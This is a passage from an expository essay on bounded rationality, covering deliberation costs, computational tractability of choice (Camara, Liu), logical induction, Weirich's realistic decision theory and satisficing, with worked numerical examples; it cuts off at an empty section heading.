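The theory has a serious drawback as a norm, because an agent that follows it can violate stochastic dominance. Suppose an agent values every dollar equally and counts a third prize as a cost of 47 cents. It would reject a lottery that replaced the 60% chance of $20 with a 30% chance each of $20.10 and $20.20, even though the new lottery is certain to do at least as well and may do better. The effort of understanding the extra prize can't excuse this choice, because the theory attaches the cost to the lottery itself, and the cost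 remains after the agent has understood the lottery perfectly. Halpern and Pass's model instead attaches the cost to the algorithm the agent uses, so an agent that had already compared the two lotteries would have incurred the cost of comparing them and would take the better one.

### Deciding how long to think

Ortega and colleagues argue against subtracting the cost of deliberation from utility, because deciding how long to think also uses resources. Suppose an agent lacks the resources to maximize U(x). Telling it to maximize U(x) − C(x) instead, where C(x) is the cost of evaluating x, gives it another maximization problem, which is usually harder. Solving that problem has its own cost, and including this cost creates a third problem, and so on without end.

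Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tries to show that this regress doesn't make the approach inconsistent. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a mystery prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can also try to work out whether the number is prime, so we should add that to its options, along with any uncertainty about whether its calculator can handle the problem. Buying a book of algorithms, which could reduce this uncertainty, is another option, and the agent may be unsure how useful the book is.

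Lipman proves that if we keep expanding the model in this way, we eventually reach one that needs no further expansion, though this may take further steps after an ordinary infinite sequence of them. In the final model, every way the agent could improve its view of the problem is already one of its options, and the agent takes the option it perceives as best. The theorist, not the agent, goes through these steps to construct the model.

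This answers Savage's worry about paradox, but it gives an agent little guidance. Lipman allows the agent's perceptions to be totally inaccurate, so an agent that always perceives its first impulse as best would count as choosing optimally. He also assumes that the agent can pick out the option it perceives as best without further thought, even though the final set of options may be vast.

Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by removing the decision about when to stop. Their agent tries to maximize U, improving its answer until something interrupts it. To an observer, the agent appears to have maximized utility minus a cost, though it never considered the cost. This works as a description of limited agents, but it gives no way to judge whether the interruption came at a good time, which an agent that can choose when to stop needs to know.

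A more practical reply is that the stakes usually shrink at each higher level of deliberation. Take the analysis with a 0.3 chance of a gain of 20, and suppose it costs 5, so it is worth 1 on average. Suppose also that the agent thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If it could find out which, it would do the analysis only when the chance was 0.5, for an average gain of ½ × (10 − 5) = 2.5. Finding out is therefore worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, whereas the analysis itself is worth 6 before subtracting its cost. Thinking about whether to find out can't be worth more than 1.5 either, so the agent can reasonably stop there if even a moment's thought costs more than that.

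The agent still needs a way to get these estimates. Halpern and Pass admit that their model assigns probabilities to events such as a program finishing within 10,000 steps, and that calculating these probabilities takes computation too. They suggest that an agent could start with a set of probabilities and narrow it down as it computes. Horvitz's approach lets engineers do some of this work in advance by measuring how an algorithm's answers improve over time and giving the system a rule for when to stop. The engineers' deliberation also uses resources, but they only have to do it once for a rule that the system can use many times.

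### Whether a cost can excuse anything

We can make any behaviour optimal by choosing a suitable cost of deliberation. If an agent picks the worst option, we can say that every other option would have taken too much effort to evaluate. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that for any policy, we can construct an objective that it maximizes. This is the same triviality problem that arises when we redescribe outcomes to include regret.

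As with regret, we can measure the cost of deliberation in some choices and use it to predict others. Suppose an agent whose default gives two actions equal probability chooses the better one 73% of the time when their utilities differ by 1. In Ortega and Braun's model, β must then be 1, so the agent should choose the better action 88% of the time when the utilities differ by 2. If it still does so only 73% of the time, the model with a fixed β is wrong about this agent.

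Axioms provide another kind of test. In Dong and Mononen's theory, changing a prize that two lotteries share must not reverse the agent's ranking, unless the change makes the prize coincide with another one. If the ranking reverses without such a coincidence, no cost of the kind the theory allows can explain the agent's preferences. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee's result provides a similar test for rules that stop, because a finite amount of evidence can refute the axioms that characterize those rules.

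Passing such tests may not show that the agent uses its resources well. Bhandari applies the exponential formula to shoppers and derives several classical laws of demand, such as the law that shoppers buy less of a good when its price rises and they receive compensation for the increase. The derivation works for any function U, whether or not U represents what the shoppers want. Shoppers could therefore obey these laws, which economists have often treated as signs of utility maximization, while systematically pursuing the wrong things.

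To criticize an agent for thinking too little, we need to know how much of its resources thinking uses, and we need to learn this from something other than its choices. If we infer β only from the agent's mistakes, we can't distinguish an agent that lacks the resources to think more from one that has them but doesn't make the effort.

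## Choices too hard to compute

An agent can weigh the resources a calculation would use against its benefit only if it could finish the calculation, and some decisions would take longer to calculate than any agent has. If obeying the axioms of expected utility theory means getting such decisions right, a limited agent can't obey them.

### When decisions interact

Suppose someone has to make 50 yes-or-no decisions. There are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) ways to combine the answers. A computer that evaluated a billion combinations per second would take 13 days to go through them all. With 60 decisions, it would take more than 36 years.

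This search is unnecessary if the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts. The person can then make each decision separately, with 50 easy comparisons. But caution about risk often makes decisions interact. Camara (2020), in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, gives the example of an insurer deciding which of many clients' contracts to accept. Suppose the insurer has $10 million and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. One contract gains $6 million in a wet year and loses $5 million in a dry one, another does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Accepting only one contract is as good as having about $8.9 million for certain, so the insurer should reject either one if it is offered alone. The two together guarantee a gain of $1 million, so it should accept both.

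Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. If the time grows with the square of the length, a problem twice as long takes four times as long to solve. If an algorithm checks every combination of yes-or-no decisions, each extra decision doubles the time, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more decisions in the same time.

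### Consistent choices and separate decisions

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, adds tractability to the expected utility axioms. In his model, an outcome is a list of quantities x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, such as the incomes from n investments, and the agent chooses between lotteries over these lists. The menus it may face include every pair of lotteries and "product menus", in which it makes n decisions, none of which limits the others. A product menu with 50 yes-or-no decisions has a short description but about 10¹⁵ options.

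Camara counts an agent as rational if a single continuous utility function explains its choices from every menu. The agent is tractable if a Turing machine could make all those choices in polynomial time.

His first theorem concerns agents that don't care which component of the outcome is which, as an investor may not care which asset a dollar comes from. If such an agent is both rational and tractable, its utility function must have the form

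u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

The agent then chooses as if it used narrow choice bracketing, making each decision without considering the others. An investor who cares only about total income must therefore be risk-neutral about money. For example, if the investor's utility were the square root of total income, two incomes of 1 would together have a utility of 1.41, but adding their separate utilities would give 2.

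The proof shows that any other agent of this kind could solve a problem known to be hard. Suppose someone can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so their utility is 1 if they get any fruit and 0 if they get none. For each of 50 fruits, they must choose one of two suppliers. Each supplier delivers only on certain days, and on each day exactly two suppliers deliver, each with a different fruit. The person will need fruit on one randomly chosen day. Their expected utility is the share of days on which at least one of their chosen suppliers delivers, so to maximize it they must choose suppliers that together cover as many days as possible.

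This is MAX 2-SAT, the problem of making as many "this or that" statements true as possible. A polynomial-time algorithm for it exists only if P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most experts think the two classes differ, including 88% of the theoretical computer scientists who answered a 2018 poll. Camara shows that a similar construction works for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum of separate utilities.

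If the components of an outcome are not interchangeable, a consistent agent can take some interactions into account. Suppose someone is choosing one of ten cities to live in and whether to buy each of 40 products. The value of each product, such as snow boots, depends on the city but not on the other products. For each city, the person can decide about the products one at a time, and then compare the ten resulting plans. Deciding about the products takes 800 evaluations across the ten cities. Camara calls this method dynamic choice bracketing. He proves that every rational and tractable agent chooses as if it used a version of this method in which the groups of decisions considered together stay small.

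To measure how much decisions interact, he draws a dot for each decision and a line between any two that interact. The Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots that can remain after we delete dots, or merge pairs joined by a line, until every remaining dot has a line to every other. For a rational and tractable agent, this number can grow at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of decisions. In the cities example, it stays the same however many products there are.

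These theorems may help explain why people often bracket their choices, but they can't be the whole explanation, because people also do it in experiments with only two decisions and four combinations, which are easy to check. Perhaps they are applying a habit that is useful in larger problems.

### Consistency or a good result

An agent whose true objective is intractable can still obey the axioms by maximizing a simpler utility function. Camara proves that this may lead to very poor choices.

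Suppose an agent wants to maximize the expected square root of its total winnings. It faces 100 decisions, and in each it can take a common ticket or a special one. A machine draws a number from 1 to 102. Every common ticket pays 1 if the number is 101 or 102. The special ticket for the first decision pays 1 if the number is 1, the one for the second pays 1 if it is 2, and so on.

An agent that considers each decision separately takes the common ticket every time, because it is twice as likely to pay. It has a 2/102 chance of winning 100, which has a utility of 10, so its expected utility is about 0.20. If it took one common ticket and 99 special ones, it would win 1 with probability 101/102, for an expected utility of 0.99. Deciding separately therefore achieves about 20% of the best expected utility. With 10,000 decisions, it achieves 2%.

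Dynamic choice bracketing does not avoid this problem. Its utility function must leave a large set of decisions that don't interact with each other, and we can build the same menu from those. For this objective and many others, the fraction of the best result that a rational and tractable agent can guarantee falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

An agent that gives up the axioms can do much better with a greedy algorithm. The agent makes the decisions in order, choosing the best option given its earlier choices and assuming that later decisions will yield nothing. In the example, it takes a common ticket first. A second common ticket would add only (2/102) × 0.41 ≈ 0.008 to its expected utility, while a special ticket adds 1/102 ≈ 0.010, so it takes special tickets from then on. This happens to be the best possible combination. On any product menu, the greedy algorithm guarantees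 at least half of the best result, provided that more is never worse and extra gains have diminishing value.

The greedy agent violates continuity, because its earlier decisions have strict priority over later ones, as in lexicographic utility. Another way to improve on a consistent agent is to run both the greedy algorithm and a consistent procedure, then take whichever result is better by the agent's true objective. The combined agent does at least as well as the consistent procedure on every menu and still guarantees at least half of the best result, but its choices don't maximize any single utility function.

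Camara calls this a choice trilemma. For these objectives, an agent can have any two of rationality, tractability and a guaranteed share of the best result, but not all three.

This weakens the practical case for obeying the axioms. Money pumps show that an inconsistent agent can end up with less than it could have had, but so can an agent with limited computing power that insists on consistency. Measured by the same objective, it may lose almost everything it could have gained. A constructivist might object that the agent has no "true objective" apart from the utility function its choices reveal. However, we can learn the objective from the agent's choices between two lotteries at a time, which are easy if it can calculate the utility of each outcome, and then see that its choices from large menus don't serve that objective.

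### Signals that are hard to interpret

A choice can be intractable even with two options and two possible states of the world. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) considers an agent that receives a signal and knows the process that produced it, but hasn't been told how likely the signal is in each state. For example, a doctor may know every step of a computer program that analyses a blood sample without knowing how often it reports "positive" for healthy patients.

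Suppose the program generates a random string. It reports "positive" for an ill patient if the string satisfies one logical formula, and for a healthy patient if the string satisfies another. If only one formula can be satisfied, a positive result reveals whether the patient is ill. But working out which formula can be satisfied may be intractable for the doctor. Liu proves that choosing the option with the highest expected utility after every signal is tractable only if one option is best in every state, so that the agent can ignore the signal.

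Settling for less than the best option doesn't help much. Suppose patients are equally likely to be ill or healthy, and the right treatment decision is worth 10 and the wrong one 5. A doctor who treats everyone gets at least 50% of the best expected utility, whatever the program reports. No deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 50% after every signal.

If the doctor cares only about the average over all signals, treating everyone guarantees at least 75% of the best average, because it is worth 7.5 and even perfect information would be worth only 10. Guaranteeing more than 75% is again intractable if the number of possible signals is unlimited. But if the program has only 20 possible results, the doctor can simulate it many times for each condition and count how often each result appears. By Liu's bound, about 13,600 simulations per condition are enough for a 99% chance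 of achieving at least 95% of the best average.

All these results rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Rational, tractable and symmetric agents decide separately (Camara) | P ≠ NP |
| All rational and tractable agents use dynamic choice bracketing (Camara) | The non-uniform exponential time hypothesis: some problems in NP take roughly exponential time, even with a moderate amount of advice prepared for each problem size |
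| Such agents can't guarantee a fixed share of the best result (Camara) | Some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution, even with such advice |
| Exact choice after every signal is intractable (Liu) | P ≠ PP: no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether most inputs satisfy a formula |
| Improving on a fixed option after every signal is intractable (Liu) | P ≠ NP |
| Improving on a fixed option on average is intractable (Liu) | BPP ≠ SZK: no fast randomized algorithm can always tell whether two random processes give nearly the same results or very different ones |

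P ≠ PP is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP. The exponential time hypothesis, the assumption about advice, and BPP ≠ SZK are all stronger than P ≠ NP, though some cryptography depends on problems in SZK being hard.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A problem is intractable if every algorithm is too slow on some cases, even if most cases are easy. Camara argues in *Tractable Choice* that objecting to this worst-case standard is objecting to the definition of rationality. Suppose an algorithm finds the best option within a minute in 99% of cases but needs a year for the rest. An agent can run it for a minute and pick something else if it hasn't finished. This agent is tractable, but it isn't rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, which allows no exceptions.

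Camara is right about what the axioms require, but the example also shows that the agent may lose little by violating them. An agent that would rarely meet a hard case can come close to satisfying the axioms in practice. Tractability also doesn't limit what an agent can do with a fixed, finite set of menus, because it could store the right answers in advance, though somebody would still have to find them. The theorems therefore show that, for some preferences, a limited agent can't obey the axioms on every menu, but not that it will usually choose badly. Whether a standard that nobody can fully meet still applies to limited agents is a separate question.

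In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue that hard cases do matter for people. They use the knapsack problem, in which someone must fill a bag with the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The values of the items add up, but the limit means that choosing one item leaves less room for others. One of their examples has ten items and a weight limit of 265. Choosing items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until the next one doesn't fit gives a total value of 322. The best combination weighs exactly 265 and is worth 375.

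In an experiment by Murawski and Bossaerts, people had up to five minutes to solve problems like this with 10 to 12 items. The researchers rated each problem by how many items a solver would have to choose by trial and error before filling the rest of the bag by value per unit of weight. About 77% of participants found the best combination when that number was zero, compared with about 7% when it was four.

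This is good evidence that people fail more often when a problem requires more search, but weaker evidence that intractability limits them, because a computer can check every combination of 12 items almost instantly. The participants also rarely used all their time, so some may have stopped because a better answer didn't seem worth the effort. Bossaerts and colleagues report that the hardest cases of several problems lie within a narrow range, but that many of the real cases researchers have studied are very complex. Nobody knows how common such cases are in everyday life.

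They have a stronger reply to the idea that an agent need only act as if it maximized expected utility. An agent whose choices always matched a maximizer's would have solved the maximizer's problem, however it made them. An intractable problem is therefore just as hard for an agent that never thinks about utilities. Such an agent can't always come close either, because many problems are intractable even to approximate well. For the knapsack problem, however, fast algorithms can guarantee 99% of the best value, or any other share below 100%.

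### Is completeness itself too demanding?

Bossaerts and colleagues also think completeness is implausible because it requires too many comparisons. They calculate that ranking the 1,024 possible bundles of ten goods could take 102,247,563 comparisons, but that is the number of ways to rank ten items with ties allowed. The bundles form only 523,776 pairs, and a standard sorting method needs fewer than 10,000 comparisons to rank them. The worry is still reasonable for a supermarket with 40,000 products, since nobody could list all its bundles.

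But completeness doesn't require a list, as Gustafsson argued using the example of a calculator. The hard part is finding the best of a vast number of bundles, so an agent could have complete preferences and still be unable to act on them.

In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild asks when an algorithm with unlimited time could calculate an agent's utility function. He assumes that for any simple lottery, one with finitely many outcomes and rational-number probabilities, one algorithm can gradually list everything the agent strictly prefers to it, and another can list everything the agent finds strictly worse. He also assumes that the preferences are suitably continuous and obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He proves that the agent maximizes the expectation of a computable utility function, and that we can calculate this function from the agent's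 preferences.

An algorithm may never be able to confirm that the traveller is indifferent between Rome and a 0.7 chance of Paris, because it would have to wait forever to be sure that no preference between them appears on either list. But it will eventually find that the traveller prefers Rome to a 0.699 chance of Paris, and prefers a 0.701 chance of Paris to Rome. These two preferences give Rome's utility to within about 0.001, and the algorithm can narrow the gap as far as we like.

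Lopez-Wild's theorem covers infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible amount of money. He proves the converse, that maximizing a computable utility function produces preferences of this kind, only for sets of outcomes that meet a further technical condition. Whether that condition is necessary is an open question. The theorem also applies only to lotteries with known probabilities, so it doesn't resolve doubts about Savage's theory. A computable utility function may also take longer to calculate than an agent will exist. The theorem therefore shows that the axioms don't require infinite computing power to represent an agent's preferences, but it doesn't show how much they require, which a limited agent needs to know.

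### Being certain of every theorem

The best way to fill the bag from the ten items follows from their values and weights, so a logically omniscient agent would already know it. Someone who doesn't know it could try random combinations and adjust their beliefs after each one, but Bossaerts and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to learn. There are 82 ways to fill the bag until nothing else fits. If each random attempt is equally likely to produce any of them, 30 attempts have about a 31% chance of including the best. A 95% chance requires about 244 attempts, whereas listing every possibility takes 82 steps. (Bossaerts and colleagues give 5% for 30 attempts and about 400 attempts for a 95% chance, but these don't follow from a 1 in 82 chance.)

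This counts against random sampling, which Savage's theory doesn't require. The deeper problem, which Savage noticed, is that his theory doesn't allow an agent to be uncertain about the distant digit of π, because the probability axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10 is therefore incoherent.

The usual argument against incoherence is that a bookmaker could exploit it. Suppose the agent charges 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7. If the digit is 7, a bookmaker who buys the bet is guaranteed to win 90 cents. But the bookmaker can only know this by calculating the digit. Between two parties that can't do the calculation, 10 cents seems to be the right price.

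In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weakening the axioms to fit what an agent knows. A person may know p and know that p implies q, but not know q because they haven't put the two together. Hacking treats a statement as possible for someone if they don't know that it is false, and asks for coherence only relative to these possibilities. The agent can then give each digit a probability of 1/10 until it learns the answer, but giving 7 a probability of 0.9 would be just as coherent. By this standard, an agent that never thinks about how its beliefs are connected will also have few inconsistencies to correct.

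Daniel Garber took a different approach in 1983. He was trying to explain how a scientist can become more confident in a theory by discovering that it implies something already known, as Einstein did when he found that general relativity explained Mercury's orbit. Garber adds statements of the form "T implies E" to the agent's language and treats each as a basic statement with no internal structure, so the agent can be uncertain about it. The main constraint is that if T and "T implies E" are both true, E must be too:

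P(T and E and "T implies E") = P(T and "T implies E")

Suppose a scientist gives a theory a probability of 0.2. They think the theory has a 0.5 chance of implying the known orbit if it is true, and a 0.1 chance if it is false. When they discover that it does imply the orbit, their confidence in the theory rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.08) ≈ 0.56.

Garber's agent doesn't have to know every theorem of mathematics, but it must still recognize every truth that depends only on words such as "and", "or" and "not". Checking whether a formula with 50 basic statements is such a truth can require going through about 10¹⁵ cases, and if an algorithm could do this for every formula in polynomial time, P would equal NP. Garber's repair therefore lets the agent be uncertain about π but still leaves it with an intractable task. Like Hacking's, it doesn't determine which probability the agent should give the digit.

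### Learning what to expect from mathematics

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 to describe how an agent could form good beliefs about mathematics before it has proofs. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement, worth $1 if the statement is true. Each day the market prices some of the shares, and each price is the agent's probability for that statement. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. The agent satisfies their criterion if no trader using a polynomial-time algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

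Suppose the market keeps pricing statements of the form "this distant digit of π is 7" at 20 cents, although only a tenth of them are true. A trader could sell a share in each new statement and gain about 10 cents on average. If it kept its early stakes small to limit its losses, its profits would grow without limit, so the market would fail the criterion. If no efficient method can predict the digits better than chance, the prices must approach 10 cents.

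Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion. They also prove that any agent that meets it settles on a fixed probability for each statement, and that these probabilities are coherent in the limit. If an efficient algorithm generates a series of theorems, the agent's confidence in each new theorem approaches certainty as the series continues, even if the proofs are too long to find in time.

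All these guarantees hold only in the limit. We could change an agent's prices in any way for the first million days and it would still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion doesn't rule out any price today. No algorithm can compute in general how long a price will take to settle, and Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is far too slow to use. An agent that must bet now can still use the method of treating its record on similar questions as evidence. If about a tenth of the digits the agent has seen are 7s, and it knows no way to predict the next digit, it has a good reason to pay about 10 cents for the bet.

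Logical induction concerns beliefs, but an agent must also make choices. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a theory of bounded inductive rationality for agents that face an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The agent considers hypotheses, which are efficient algorithms that recommend an option and promise a reward, and it also estimates the reward it will get. To be rational in their sense, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must also keep testing its recommendations, and may reject the hypothesis only if the resulting rewards fall short of its promises.

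One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis starts with some money and bids for the right to choose. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much gradually runs out of money. Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between 5 cents and a bet that pays $1 if a new distant digit of π is 7. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 10 cents will keep its promise on average. The agent must therefore learn to do about as well as it would by always taking the bet, although it can't calculate the digits and doesn't need a probability for them.

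This guarantee also concerns only long-run averages, so the agent may choose badly any finite number of times. Learning is risky too, because the agent has to test hypotheses that may be wrong by following their recommendations. It loses little from a bad test if the bet is for a dollar and it can bet again tomorrow. But the theory doesn't protect an agent whose first mistake could be fatal, and its guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that will decide only once.

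## Weaker standards for limited agents

If an agent can't find the option with the highest expected utility, we can keep the theory and require less of the agent. What we can relax depends on how we read "maximize expected utility". As a procedure, it requires the agent to list its options, estimate probabilities and utilities, and do the calculation. As a standard, it applies only to the resulting choice, so an agent meets it even if it chooses the best option by habit or luck. As an ideal, it describes a perfectly rational agent that others should try to resemble.

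The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses arithmetic to illustrate the difference between a standard and advice. Peano's axioms, the usual foundation of arithmetic, are the standard for both children and adults, but they don't tell a teacher how to teach addition. Teaching methods have to fit the learner. Similarly, the same option can be best for two agents even if they should use different methods to look for it.

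### Removing idealizations one at a time

Weirich's *Change in the Decision Sciences* (2018) compares decision theory to physics. Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume at a constant temperature. When the temperature varies, physicists use the combined gas law instead, but a larger volume still tends to lower the pressure. Weirich likewise starts with an agent that knows what every option would bring about, evaluates those outcomes without effort, and has finitely many options with precise utilities. This agent should choose the option with the highest utility. If it doesn't know what its options would bring about, it should maximize expected utility instead.

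Weirich next considers an agent that can process only a limited number of considerations without effort. It can ignore whatever its options have in common. Suppose two job offers differ only in salary and commute, which together add 7 to the value of one job and 4 to the value of the other. Everything else the agent cares about adds 500 to each. The totals are 507 and 504, but the agent only needs to compare 7 with 4. This shortcut relies on Weirich's assumption that the values of an agent's basic concerns add up.

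An easy method like this can also remove an agent's excuse for failing to maximize. Weirich uses "irrational" in its ordinary sense, in which an irrational choice deserves blame. An agent has a good excuse if it can't identify the best option, or if the decision doesn't matter enough to justify the effort. Neither excuse applies once the agent can find the best option without effort.

Agents also make mistakes, which Weirich discusses in *Realistic Decision Theory* (2004). As Morton (2005) explains in a review of the book, Weirich holds that agents who can freely correct their mistakes should maximize utility after correcting every relevant mistake they can, while agents with limited cognitive powers should maximize after a reasonable effort to do so. Some mistakes no longer need correcting. For example, someone may have started taking trains because of an irrational fear of flying and then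 discovered that trains are comfortable, which makes the preference for trains reasonable despite its origin.

Weirich also evaluates a choice separately from the process that led to it. Someone who has good evidence of a coming crash but sells their shares because of a horoscope has made the right choice in the wrong way.

In *Utility maximization generalized* (2008), Weirich extended the principle to agents with incomplete utilities and to imperfectly rational ones. We can apply his ideas to a renter who has until noon to choose an apartment. She scores each apartment out of 10 for space and for commute, but has no precise rate of exchange between the two qualities. She is willing to give space any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to the commute.

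| Apartment | Space | Commute | Value if space has a weight of 0.4 | Value if space has a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| C, as she misread it | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Under Weirich's rule for imprecise utilities, she may take any apartment that is best at some weight she accepts. Because she misread C's commute, C seems best when space has a weight of 0.4. If she could check a map in a few seconds, she should, and she must then choose A or B. If she has neither a map nor the time to find one, she may choose C, although B is better at every weight. She also isn't at fault for missing an apartment that scores 9 on both counts if she had no time to open its listing.

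### Can the agent use the standard?

Morton doubts that limited agents can follow Weirich's rules. To apply them, an agent has to recognize which of its mistakes it can correct and estimate how much effort correcting them would take. Morton thinks an agent that can't do this "looks a lot like you and me". The renter, for example, won't check a map if it never occurs to her that she misread the listing. This is a strong objection to the rules as a procedure, but Weirich mainly offers them as a standard. An observer who knows about the map can still use them to judge the renter, even though they don't help her much.

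Morton also points out that correcting some mistakes and then maximizing could give worse results than another procedure. This can happen when mistakes offset each other. Suppose a house costs $75,000, needs $20,000 of repairs, and will then be worth $100,000 to the buyer, for a gain of $5,000. The buyer thinks it will be worth only $90,000 but also thinks the repairs will cost only $10,000, so he expects the same gain and buys the house. If he has time to correct only the repair estimate, he expects a loss of $5,000 and turns down a good purchase.

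Weirich's general answer to objections about procedures is to count the time and effort spent deciding, which may favour a shortcut. Morton replies that, for the same reason, an agent could decide early in life never to maximize expected utility again. Expected utility would still explain why that was a good decision, though the agent would no longer use it. Morton suspects there may be no rules for limited agents to follow, just as few philosophers expect to find rules for what to believe. We have useful principles for weighing evidence, but together they don't form a procedure.

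According to Buchak's (2009) review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez argues more generally that no single version of decision theory can guide agents, assess them and explain their behaviour. An agent can guide itself only by what it currently believes and wants, but someone assessing the agent may also consider what it overlooked. Bermúdez (2010) warns that making the theory more realistic in one respect may therefore make it less realistic in another. His example is resolute choice, which means carrying out earlier plans. This looks sensible over an agent's whole life, but at the moment of choice the agent may see no reason to defer to a preference it no longer has.

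Bermúdez also thinks that a theory can't assess agents unless it can guide them, because consistent beliefs and desires matter only through their role in deliberation. Buchak finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If we can criticize an agent for overlooking an option, we already assess the agent by something it couldn't have used in its deliberation. She prefers to accept that a standard may assess agents without guiding them. Alternatively, she suggests, we could judge an agent's rationality only by the facts available to it and treat overlooking an option as a different kind of fault. Weirich's excuses fit this alternative well, since they let us say that the renter reasonably chose C even though B was better.

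### Looking for something good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in the 1950s as a procedure for agents that can't compare all their options. The agent sets an aspiration level, the least value it would consider good enough. It examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. It lowers the level if good options prove hard to find and raises it if they are easy to find.

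Suppose a renter starts with an aspiration level of 80 out of 100 and lowers it by 5 each time she rejects an apartment. The first apartment is worth 55, so she rejects it and lowers the level to 75. She then rejects apartments worth 62 and 48, which brings the level down to 65. The fourth is worth 71, so she takes it and never sees the fifth, which is worth 90.

The main dispute about satisficing is whether it competes with maximizing or is a way to maximize when searching is costly. We can test this by giving the renter more information. Suppose she knows that each apartment is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, that each viewing costs her 2, and that there will always be another apartment to see. If an apartment worth a is already available, the next has a (100 − a)/100 chance of being better, by (100 − a)/2 on average. Another viewing is therefore worth its cost only if

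(100 − a)²/200 > 2

This holds when a is below 80, so an expected utility maximizer would set an aspiration level of 80.

| Aspiration level | Average number of viewings | Average value of the apartment she takes | Average value after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

With this information, the renter should never lower the level, because she can learn nothing about the next apartment from a run of bad ones. Lowering it makes sense if she doesn't know the market and takes her early disappointments as evidence that good apartments are rare.

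According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, critics object that choosing a suitable aspiration level may be as hard as maximizing. Someone who sets it too low may buy the first car they see. This is a fair worry, but a rough guess is enough in the renter's case, because any level from 60 to 90 gives her an average of at least 75, compared with the best possible 80.

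On a common reading of Simon, satisficing is itself the standard of rational choice, not a second-best substitute for maximizing. Suppose the renter's level is 65 and she gets two offers at once, worth 71 and 90, and can see at a glance which is better. On this reading, she may rationally take the worse one, because both are good enough. A defender could reply that comparing options usually takes effort, but a maximizer can also take that effort into account. Satisficing is therefore easier to defend as a method of maximizing when choosing takes effort.

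An exception is a decision with no best option. If someone can name any whole number and receive that many units of utility, every number is worse than the next, so no choice maximizes utility. Weirich treats satisficing as a generalization of maximizing for such cases.

The philosopher John Pollock argued that we can't reasonably expect to find the best plan, and that often there isn't one. A week with 300 yes-or-no decisions allows 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, plans, not counting contingencies such as what to do if the car won't start. He thought an agent should adopt a plan that is good enough and keep looking for small improvements to it. Unlike the renter, who stops searching once she has an apartment, Pollock's agent treats every plan as provisional.

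### "Ought" implies "can"

Many people argue that a standard can't apply to agents who are unable to meet it. In the encyclopedia's example, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground, and Beth can't lift it. She may have a duty to call for help, but not to lift the truck. Similarly, perhaps agents who can't do the calculation aren't required to maximize expected utility.

Christopher Cherniak used a similar argument against the requirement that all of a person's beliefs be consistent. Checking 140 logically independent beliefs with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, takes 2¹⁴⁰ lines, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². By the encyclopedia's account, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes the lines as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.)

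The argument is convincing about blame, since inability is a good excuse, and Weirich's sense of "irrational" already includes blame. But whether the excuse holds depends on how the inability arose. If the renter had all week to read the listings and started ten minutes before noon, she can't excuse a bad choice by saying she ran out of time. We can blame her for starting late, even if she did as well as she could in those ten minutes.

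It is also convincing about advice. To be useful, advice has to mention something the agent can recognize, such as an apartment worth at least 80. Telling the renter to take the apartment with the highest expected utility is like telling someone to open a safe by entering the right combination, because the renter doesn't know which apartment that is.

However, the safe example also shows why the argument doesn't refute the standard itself. Someone who doesn't know the combination can still physically enter it. Likewise, nothing stops the renter from taking the best apartment, but she can't reliably identify it. The argument is stronger against a requirement to choose correctly from every possible menu. If Camara's assumptions about computation are right, then for many objectives no agent with realistic computing power has a method for doing this.

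An agent's inability to meet an ideal doesn't show that the ideal is wrong. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that evidence can support a belief that a person is unable to form. For example, a mother may be unable to believe that her son committed a crime, although her evidence clearly shows that he did. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this extends to rational action, where "ought" seems more closely tied to what someone can do. But an apartment can be better for the renter whether or not she can work this out, so we can keep the ranking of options even if we no longer require her to choose the best.

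### Getting closer to the ideal

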